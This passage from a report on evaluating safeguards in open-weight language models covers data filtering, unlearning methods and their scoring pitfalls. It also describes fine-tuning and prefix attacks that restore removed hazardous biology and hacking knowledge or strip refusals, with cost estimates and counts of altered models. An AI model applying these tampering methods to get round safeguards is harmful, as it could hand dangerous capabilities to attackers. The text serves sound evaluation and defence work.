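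Maini and colleagues also suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it reliably, which could explain why the filtered model was more vulnerable to examples. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for tendencies but not for scientific knowledge. Their distinction fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the two sets of experiments also differed in model size, chat training and how the answers were scored.

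### Hacking skill and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking falls on both sides of that distinction because it requires specific knowledge of software flaws and general programming ability, which developers want to keep. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much hacking skill can survive when a developer removes only the material about security.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article about the announcement, Moonshot noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a phase similar to O'Brien and colleagues' annealing. The other was a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

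It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program with its usual protections switched on. The table gives the results Constantin reports.

| Model | Tasks solved |
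|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but prevented only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Maier reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open-weight models from surpassing the hacking ability of the best existing models, including closed ones. By that standard, the comparison with closed models matters most. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but outsiders can't check this because the test is internal.

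Moonshot also intervened much later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. On the Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was probably still in the weights when the new training began. Strong general coding ability may account for the rest of K3.1 Pro's security ability.

The published comparison covers an attacker who uses the released model unmodified. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores what Moonshot removed. On this benchmark there would be little to restore, because the version without the cuts scored only 9.5 points higher. An attacker who wanted a capable hacking model could use the released one without fine-tuning it.

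## How do scoring choices make removal look stronger or weaker?

The same attack can appear to succeed or fail depending on how the evaluator scores the answers. For example, the attack on the activations of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models worked on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in ones.

### Picking a letter or producing the answer

The usual WMDP score depends on a single token, the letter of the chosen option. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* compares it with a score based on the whole answer. Let $q$ be a question, $a_1$ to $a_4$ its four possible answers, and $p$ a prompt that contains both the question and the lettered options. Letter scoring counts as the answer of model $M$

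$$\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Pr(\ell\mid p;M)$$

Text scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and picks the answer that the model finds most likely to follow the question:

$$\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}}\frac{1}{|a|}\log\Pr(a\mid q;M)$$

Here $|a|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and dividing by it keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. Letter scoring lets the model compare the options and rule some out. Text scoring prevents that, though it can miss knowledge if the model would have worded the right answer differently.

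Feng and colleagues re-examined the optimised prefix that had raised an RMU model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 53.9% when scored by answer letter. When they scored the text of the answer instead, accuracy with the prefix was only 26.3%. It is unclear whether that is close to chance, because the paper describes the second measurement both as a choice among the four answer texts, where guessing scores 25%, and as a check on what the model wrote freely, where guessing scores almost nothing. Either way, letter scoring made the attack look far more successful and the removal correspondingly weaker.

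Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap. Unlearned models returned to about the original model's accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring, and the gap was largest for NPO. In relearning studies that score only letters, some of the recovery may therefore come from models regaining the ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

The format of the attacker's data also affects how strong removal looks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one that had unlearned multiple-choice questions and one that had unlearned research papers, on retain-set data in both formats. Relearning generally took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning, so an evaluator who tries only the other format will overestimate the effort an attacker needs.

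A further test searched for the shortest added text that would make a model answer each question correctly, and counted the question as recovered if that text was short enough. The test used 100 questions from each WMDP subject and three definitions of a correct answer. The table compares two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B with the original.

| What counts as correct | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more likely than the other three | Slightly fewer recovered | Slightly fewer recovered |
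| The right letter is more likely than any other token | Far fewer recovered | Far fewer recovered |
| The model writes out the right answer | Fewer recovered in biology and computer security | Generally more recovered |

The second definition makes removal look stronger than the first, because an unlearned model can give the right letter a higher probability than the other three and still be more likely to write something else entirely. The added text could have supplied part of the answer, so NPO's result under the third definition doesn't mean that unlearning taught the model anything.

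### The prompt around the question

Developers train chat models on conversations wrapped in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The standard WMDP test leaves the template out. Without it, the first TAR model released for biology scored about 25%. When Qi and colleagues wrapped the same questions in Llama 3's chat template, the model consistently scored above 45%.

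With the template, the model mostly replied in free text that didn't begin with a letter, so GPT-4o or human readers had to work out which option each reply chose. They counted unclear replies as wrong, which could only lower the score. Qi and colleagues also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, which they had found to raise this model's accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the template, but it shows that the standard test missed knowledge a user could obtain with an ordinary chat prompt and no training.

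TAR's designers independently found a likely cause. Many biology texts had got into the retain set, so training was preserving some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Part of the retain set also came from a collection of chat instructions and answers, which may be why the knowledge survived better in chat form. They removed the biology texts and released a corrected model, whose accuracy no longer jumped when Qi and colleagues used the chat template.

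Switching from sentence completion to multiple choice can also expose knowledge that remains after unlearning. Thaker and colleagues cite an earlier model that had unlearned Harry Potter through sentence completion but still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately. Testing in only one format tends to make removal look stronger, particularly if the developer used that format during unlearning.

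### Questions that a model can guess

Guessing from the answer options alone can raise a WMDP-Bio score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They also gave the options without the questions to three language models, which scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, had probably not memorised the test, because its training data ends before WMDP was published.

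All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been correct on only about 180. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions to make their harder multiple-choice version. For the fill-in version, they started from the full test and removed 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those whose answer is "all of the above".

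The table shows how the guessable questions affect the scores, in percent.

| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The strongly filtered model still answered almost half of the guessable questions correctly, which raised its overall score and made filtering look weaker. But these questions evidently measure some knowledge too, because strong filtering lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the rest. One asks what an influenza virus's polymerase does, and only one option is a true statement about biology, so a model that knows some virology can pick it without seeing the question. Removing such questions makes it harder to score well by guessing, but it may also hide part of what filtering achieved.

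Guessing may also explain some scores after an attack. A good guesser could reach both the first TAR model's 45% under the chat template and the RMU model's 53.9% with an optimised prefix. The RMU model's low text score fits that explanation, although Zephyr-7B is much smaller than the models that guessed so well. Guessing is less likely to explain scores above 60%, such as those after fine-tuning on five abstracts.

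### When a model fails because it is broken

A model can score low on hazardous biology because it is broken, as Che and colleagues' results for TAR suggested. Qi and colleagues ran the two released biology models on a wider range of tests than TAR's designers had used. They tried two prompt formats and, for the utility tests, reported the better result.

| Test | Original | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
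|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (compliance with harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

The MMLU scores of the TAR-trained models suggest a moderate loss of capability, but the models had lost nearly all their ability to solve written mathematics problems and often produced nonsense. They also complied with more harmful requests than the original model, perhaps because TAR had weakened the earlier refusal training.

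Qi and colleagues tested ordinary biology with 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", written with GPT-4o's help. They measured the perplexity of the replies, which is how improbable the text is according to an older language model, GPT-2. Perplexity is usually higher for garbled text. It averaged 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one, which fixed the leak under the chat template. The corrected model was therefore much worse at discussing basic biology, and its low WMDP-Bio score could reflect lost knowledge, a lost ability to talk about the subject, or both.

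Fan and colleagues show how letter scoring hides this kind of damage. On one WMDP question, NPO and RMU both changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer from the correct B to D. When asked to write out an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, while the RMU model wrote an incoherent sentence. NPO had made all four letters about equally unlikely, and far less likely than the tokens the model would write if unrestricted. The scoring program still had to choose one of the four letters, so the recorded answer was close to noise. RMU had kept the model's overall token probabilities closer to the original but changed the ranking of the four options.

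The table shows the results, in percentages, of repeating the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B. In the second row, a separate model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one.

| Measurement | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, letter score | 36 | 32 |
| WMDP, written answers | 28 | 34 |
| MMLU | 72 | 76 |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 51 | 53 |
| GSM8K (written mathematics) | 0 | 90 |
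| IFEval (following instructions) | 14 | 45 |

The NPO model could not solve any of the written mathematics problems, even though the two methods had roughly equal multiple-choice results. Multiple-choice tests can also understate how well a method preserves other abilities. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refusal training with DPO left written mathematics and instruction-following close to their original level, but it had no clear advantage on MMLU over methods such as NPO.

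Scoring written answers does not solve the problem by itself, because a model can also score low when its writing is damaged. The original Llama model gave answers that implied the correct one 70% of the time, compared with 38% after ELM, 16% after RMU, 2% after NPO and none after TAR. Two other judges, including GPT-4o-mini, produced much the same pattern. NPO and TAR, which scored near zero, badly damaged the model's writing. ELM's result suggests that letter scores can make removal look stronger than it is, because its best version had the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy in Che and colleagues' comparison. RMU ranked first when Fan and colleagues assessed forgetting and utility together, using both answer formats.

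The same problem affects tests of compressed models. On a benchmark based on books, 4-bit compression lowered an RMU model's score on the forget set from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered the score on the retain set from 59.6 to 25.8. Compression had mostly made the model worse at answering questions about books, so the lower forget score is not good evidence of better forgetting.

### Benchmarks that separate the two kinds of question

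Most benchmarks test forgotten and retained material in separate questions. In 2024 Thaker and colleagues tested prompts that contain both. They assumed the weakest reasonable attacker, an ordinary user who asks plain questions in English about the benchmark's subject.

One test joined two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten authors invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. Unlearned models often treated both authors the same way. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, usually did the same but sometimes answered both correctly. Gradient ascent did better on paired questions, although its answers about retained authors were worse to begin with. The usual practice of asking the questions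 separately had therefore made refusal training and ECO look more precise than they were.

In another test, Thaker and colleagues changed the MMLU questions used to check whether RMU had preserved general knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", after removing questions where it might be correct. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to reject. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance, and RMU+LAT did worse than chance. This fits Łucki and colleagues' finding that a hazardous term makes RMU distort the activations for all the text that follows it. The standard test rarely includes such terms in harmless questions, so it overstates how well RMU preserves utility.

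Fixed benchmarks can also reward methods that remove nothing. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the names of forgotten authors and replaces the reply with a refusal. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forbidden questions and none of the others. On WMDP, the first version of ECO's classifier appeared to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones perfectly because it had learned to spot the word "college" in a heading that the test software added to many of the harmless questions. Without the heading, it was right only 37% of the time. Neither the filter nor the classifier would protect an open-weight model, since both run outside it.

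Overlap between training and test data can also distort scores. Qi and colleagues found that about 75% of the questions in RepNoise's original harmfulness test also appeared in the data used to train the defence, which could make the defence look stronger. The same questions were in the attacker's data, which could make the defence look weaker, so the net effect is unclear.

### Which way each choice moves the verdict

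The table below shows whether each scoring choice usually makes removal look stronger or weaker for a given model and attacker. The last row also covers the random seeds and averages that affected the original tests of TAR.

| Choice | Removal tends to look | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only letters before an attack | Stronger | The model may still be able to write the answer |
| Scoring only letters after an attack | Weaker | The attack may restore only the ability to choose among options |
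| Scoring only the exact answer text | Stronger | The model may know the answer in other words |
| Relearning in a different format from unlearning | Stronger | The attack needs more examples |
| Using one prompt template | Stronger | Another template may bring out the knowledge |
| Keeping guessable questions | Weaker | A model without the knowledge can score well above 25% |
| Ignoring garbled replies | Stronger | General damage counts as forgetting |
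| Checking utility only with multiple choice | Usually more selective | The model may have lost the ability to write useful answers |
| Testing forgotten and retained material separately | More selective | Real questions may mix the two |
| Fitting a method to the test's wording | Stronger | The method may fail on other questions |
| Reporting one run or an average | Stronger | An attacker can keep the best result |

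## Which attackers are realistic once weights are released?

Everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights, so attackers on an open-weight model differ mainly in their data, money, skill and purpose. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts attackers by access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, a gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's design or the unlearning method used on it, and a white-box attacker has the weights. Shankar and colleagues consider gray-box attackers the most relevant to open models, but by their definition anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access, regardless of skill.

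### People who fine-tune for ordinary reasons

Many people who fine-tune an open model have no interest in weapons or hacking, but they could restore removed knowledge by accident and then share the model. Researchers have undone unlearning in 16 steps, and these users may train for much longer. For example, a hospital that makes one pass over 50,000 records at a batch size of 16 trains for about 3,100 steps.

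Users who fine-tune a model for legitimate work may also train it on data close to the removed subject. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity could improve dangerous skills as a by-product. A university group adapting a model to vaccine research, for example, might train it on virology papers. Even less closely related data can undo the removal, as ten general biology papers did with RMU. Tests that use Wikipedia text therefore represent only the mildest case of this kind of fine-tuning.

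### Downloading a version that someone else altered

A hobbyist who can't fine-tune a model can still download one that someone else has altered. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The company searched for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which people often run instead.

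Taking down an original model does little to limit access once copies exist. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

Making an altered model has also become much easier. Until late 2025 it required a working knowledge of a model's internals, but a new tool then reduced the job to a single command. The number of original altered models made each month rose from about 89 to about 338, and the number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,000.

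10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy, so the 25% is a rough estimate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different search method and found 11,598 altered models, averaging 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models probably account for much of that average, since the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models as violating its content policy.

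According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The language models in these counts had lost their refusals, not regained removed knowledge. Removing refusals takes little or no specialised data, and many people want the result for harmless purposes such as fiction. Fewer people would want a model with restored weapons knowledge, and anyone who made one might prefer to keep it private. But the same websites could distribute it, and a single upload would be enough. Suppose only one download in a million goes to someone able and willing to restore the knowledge and share the result. With more than 3 million downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b would still reach about three such people in that time. How hard an attack is for typical users is therefore a poor guide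 to what they will eventually be able to get.

### What 10,000 steps cost

A skilled individual can do the fine-tuning alone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed below the unfiltered baseline for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. They ask whether this is enough resistance and acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps add very little to the cost.

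Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. About two run the text through the model, and four work out how the weights should change. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total for O'Brien and colleagues' attack is

$$C\approx 6ND = 6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})\approx 1.3\times10^{19}$$

An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for training AI, can perform up to about 989 trillion of these operations per second. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, and at 40% of it, the attack would take one H100 about nine hours.

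*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median rental price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026, which puts the cost at about $35, or a third of a cent per step. At the $2.82 an hour listed in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the cost would be $25. O'Brien and colleagues' own set-up was less efficient and took 17 hours on two H200s, a similar processor with more memory. At Sarı's median price of $4.61 an hour for an H200, those 34 processor-hours would cost about $157.

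The cost is proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The table keeps the training text at 305 million tokens, with the same assumed efficiency of 40% and price of $3.92.

| Parameters used per token | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 9 | $35 |
| 70 billion | 90 | $350 |
| 400 billion | 510 | $2,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,300 | $5,000 |

An attacker as inefficient as O'Brien and colleagues would pay about four times as much. Larger models also must be spread across many processors, which takes more skill. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they need less computation than their total size suggests.

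A larger model might also need more or less text to relearn a subject, which the table doesn't account for. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that process protein sequences, with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. The developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Larger models were estimated to need more training to restore the lost ability. This is compatible with the earlier finding that larger language models took less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, because pretraining compute usually grows much faster than the number of parameters.

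$35 of training would not buy full recovery, but ten times as much would still cost only a few hundred dollars for a model of this size. The 10,000-step limit is useful for comparing defences, but a skilled attacker would not have to stop there. Limits of 16 or 500 steps are even less realistic.

### Is good data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. They note that producing WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and infer that collecting high-quality data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort.

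The $200,000 figure is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, because it includes writing and checking the test questions. The papers in WMDP's biology forget set already existed, so an attacker would mainly have to find and select them. But WMDP deliberately avoids the most sensitive material. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous data to be substantially harder to assemble, though they say little is known about how the effort spent collecting such data relates to its effectiveness.

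OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, they had to combine public, internal and artificially generated datasets. They note that building some of these datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Even so, they describe their data as fairly small and incomplete.

A shortage of data protects a model only if its weights don't contain the knowledge an attacker wants. Five abstracts restored nearly all the accuracy that RMU had removed, so someone attacking an unlearned model may need almost no data. The argument that a shortage of data will stop attackers is much stronger for filtered models.

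Material left out of a model's training data may still be public. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, because anyone can fine-tune an open model on public data. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly recovered the excluded knowledge in some cases. Its tests also suggest that a filtered model's activations may contain useful signals about dangerous properties even before fine-tuning.

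In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about the protein models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

These results may not carry over fully to language models. Biologists store genetic and protein sequences in large, orderly public databases, while practical knowledge of how to make a weapon may be scattered across papers or never written down. Someone who wants a language model to give practical laboratory guidance could therefore find it harder to get the necessary data.

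AI models can also reduce the work of preparing data. For example, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to create exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. GovAI describes language models helping people remove safeguards from open biology models. An attacker may therefore need less programming skill than one working alone in 2024, but someone still has to judge whether the data and the resulting model are any good.

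An attacker who already has the right papers may not need to fine-tune, because filtered models can use a document placed in the prompt. The objection that the attacker could just read the papers is reasonable for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It is weaker for an AI agent that can read hundreds of papers, write analysis software and work through a long task, because the agent would save a great deal of labour even for someone who could understand every paper.

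Data is probably the largest expense for someone attacking a well-filtered language model, but nobody has measured how large it is. Only one attacker needs to pay for it, because they can then publish the dataset or the finished model for others to use.

### An attacker with a million-dollar budget

In August 2025, OpenAI published the most detailed test of a well-funded attacker, which it had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group that has strong reinforcement learning systems and can collect its own data, but cannot train a model of similar ability from scratch. Their example of the group's computing budget is a seven-figure sum in dollars, at least 28,000 times the $35 above.

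One attack used reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning on research papers. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The second stage trained it further on biology questions and on searching the web.

Testing only the released model would have given a misleading result on one biology test, which requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the fine-tuning attack it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of its training had targeted that skill.

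OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level for biology. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model that could also search the web.

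The attack achieved less in hacking. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its improvement on professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management and stopping too early, so more hacking data would not necessarily have helped. These results are for a 2025 model, and more capable models may have fewer of these problems.

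OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the model would add little to the danger from open models already available. The comparison was cautious in one respect, since the other models did not receive the same fine-tuning and could have been more capable with it. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

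### What the gpt-oss test found about filtering

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two scored about the same on biology, so halving the data had no clear effect.

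Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. The comparison supports that conclusion only for reducing the amount of biology text, since it did not test the near-complete removal that O'Brien and colleagues attempted. A model trained on half as many papers may still encounter most of the important facts several times.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is plausible for ordinary biology text, which OpenAI cut by half, but not necessarily for the hazardous documents it filtered out. They acknowledge that adding those documents back could improve the model further, but they did not test this. Their attacker had far more money than O'Brien and colleagues' attacker but lacked the filtered documents, the data most relevant to whether the filter would withstand an attack.

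### What developers report testing

Few other developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined what the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation, reported about safety measures that matter particularly for open weights. The families included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3.

| Measure | Families whose documentation mentions it |
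|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |

Some of the six mentions of training data are only one to three sentences long, and some concern later training rather than pretraining. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have taken a measure without reporting it, but outsiders still can't tell which attackers the other nine model families would withstand.

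At least one later release came with a fine-tuning test. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) reports that the company fine-tuned its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and their hacking ability. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

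The attacker in this test is weaker than OpenAI's. The account describes removing refusals but does not mention training the models on dangerous subjects, so the attacker is more like someone who downloads one of the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face than a group trying to add new abilities. Thinking Machines does not claim to have removed hazardous knowledge, and says it is an open research question whether data filtering or later training could do so.

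Moonshot AI's published comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro involved no fine-tuning by an attacker, so it represents an even weaker attacker than the one Thinking Machines considered.

### What official guidance asks for

AISI advises giving auditors of open-weight systems full access to the model, because tests that only send prompts can't assess the risks of modifying it. It also recommends measuring worst-case capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning by someone trying to cause harm. But that could mean anything from 15 steps on five abstracts to a million-dollar programme of reinforcement learning, so the term alone doesn't specify how strong the attacker should be.

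*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, proposes that developers test how well a model resists having its refusals removed before every open release. This test would cover the most common kind of alteration, but a model could pass while still containing knowledge that its developer claims to have removed. The proposal is not a legal requirement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* says that developers decide whether to release weights solely on their own judgement, with no shared standards.

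### Where a weaker attacker is a fair assumption

A test against a weaker attacker can still support a limited claim. For example, a developer who wants to know whether ordinary customers will restore hazardous knowledge by accident needs to test with realistic customer data, including medical and biological data if they expect hospitals and laboratories to use the model. The test doesn't need to include an attacker who collects weapons-related papers.

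A developer may also aim only to delay attackers. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, beginning with a monitored service and perhaps fine-tuning on the company's own computers, so that defenders can prepare before the weights become public. A safeguard that takes months to undo could give defenders more time after release. But a safeguard that takes 10,000 training steps to undo delays a skilled person by less than a day. A useful delay would have to come from the time attackers need to collect data or work out how the safeguard functions, which the number of training steps doesn't measure.

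Tests that use only prompts or compressed copies are fair when the aim is to deter the least able users. Someone who can't train models gets less help from an unaltered model that lacks hazardous knowledge, at least until someone else uploads a version that has it. Protection from refusals is brief, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since its release. Protection could last longer when developers have filtered out the knowledge itself, because restoring it takes relevant data and fewer people have a reason to try.

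## How should an evaluator choose and report attacker assumptions?

An evaluator should begin with the claim that the developer wants to make. Testing whether the knowledge is absent from the weights requires different attacks from testing whether restoring it takes substantial resources.

To test whether the weights still contain the removed knowledge, the evaluator has to avoid teaching it to the model. The attack should carry as little information about the removed subject as possible, and the evaluator should run the same attack on a reference model that never learned the subject. To test how many resources it takes to restore the capability, the evaluator has to imitate someone who wants a useful model and doesn't care where its knowledge comes from. The evaluator should then use the strongest attack that fits a stated budget, even if it teaches the subject from scratch.

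Some developers instead claim that a release adds little to the risk from models already available, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did for Inkling. Thinking Machines also had four outside organisations test Inkling, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking. A claim of little added risk can be true of a model that contains a great deal of knowledge about pathogens, if other downloadable models contain as much, so it can't support a claim that the capability has been removed.

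### Keeping new information out of the test

Fine-tuning, and perhaps even an optimised prefix, can supply some of the answers that a test is meant to recover from the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* therefore proposes minimal information injection, the rule that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible.

The rule suits a claim that information is absent from a model. Qi and colleagues reason similarly that training text containing nothing about a subject should not restore a model's ability in that subject. When they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions, which is good evidence that much of the information behind those answers was still in the model.

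If the claim is that restoring a capability is expensive, the same rule can understate the danger. Suppose a developer has perfectly filtered a subject out of the training data. An attack that adds no information will recover nothing, so the model gets a perfect result. But someone who has the missing papers can still teach it the subject, and a long training run on a model of about 7 billion parameters costs roughly $35. The opposite mistake is to run that long attack and conclude that the knowledge was still in the model, when the model may have learned it from the papers.

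Feng and colleagues make three recommendations. One is to disclose an injection budget, a fixed limit on how much information the attacker may add. They suggest measuring this either by counting bits or by checking how much the same training teaches a model that never saw the material. Counting bits works poorly for fine-tuning. Five abstracts of 250 tokens each, written with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, could hold

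$$5\times250\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 18{,}700\ \text{bits}$$

The answers to all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions take only 2,546 bits. Measured in bits, even five abstracts would exceed any sensible budget, although they don't contain the answers to hundreds of questions on other topics.

The comparison with a reference model is more informative. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that process images as well as text, uses this comparison and keeps the attack material separate from the test material. The evaluator fixes the number of examples and steps, the learning rate and which weights may change, then repeats the comparison at several budgets. If the unlearned model's score rises from 27% to 50% while the reference model's rises from 26% to 32%, about 6 points of the unlearned model's gain probably came from what the training taught it, and most of the other 17 from knowledge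 still in the weights.

Feng and colleagues also want evaluators to report results across answer formats in a "cross-format leakage matrix". It might show how well a model chooses the letter of an answer, ranks the answer texts and writes its own answer. One clearly high score is enough to reject a claim that the capability is absent. For a claim that the capability is expensive to recover, written answers usually matter most, because few attackers need a model that can only pass a multiple-choice test.

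The remaining recommendation is to use memorisation tests. The one they favour searches for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes a model $M$ reproduce a given text $y$ exactly, and compares the two lengths in tokens:

$$\text{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If a 10-token prompt makes the model produce a 40-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 4, and the prompt is unlikely to have contained the whole sentence. A high ratio after unlearning is strong evidence that the unlearning failed, but a low ratio proves little because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it.

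### Absence does not guarantee expense

A developer who proves that a model contains no information about a capability still cannot infer that recovery will be slow. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by constructing a simple model that contains no information about the right answers and still learns them in one training step.

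They also re-examined two of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one. Language models compare tokens by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors, which they compute with the weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If someone multiplies one matrix by a number $\alpha$ and divides the other by it, the result does not change:

$$(\alpha W_Q x_i)^\top(\alpha^{-1}W_K x_j)=(W_Q x_i)^\top(W_K x_j)$$

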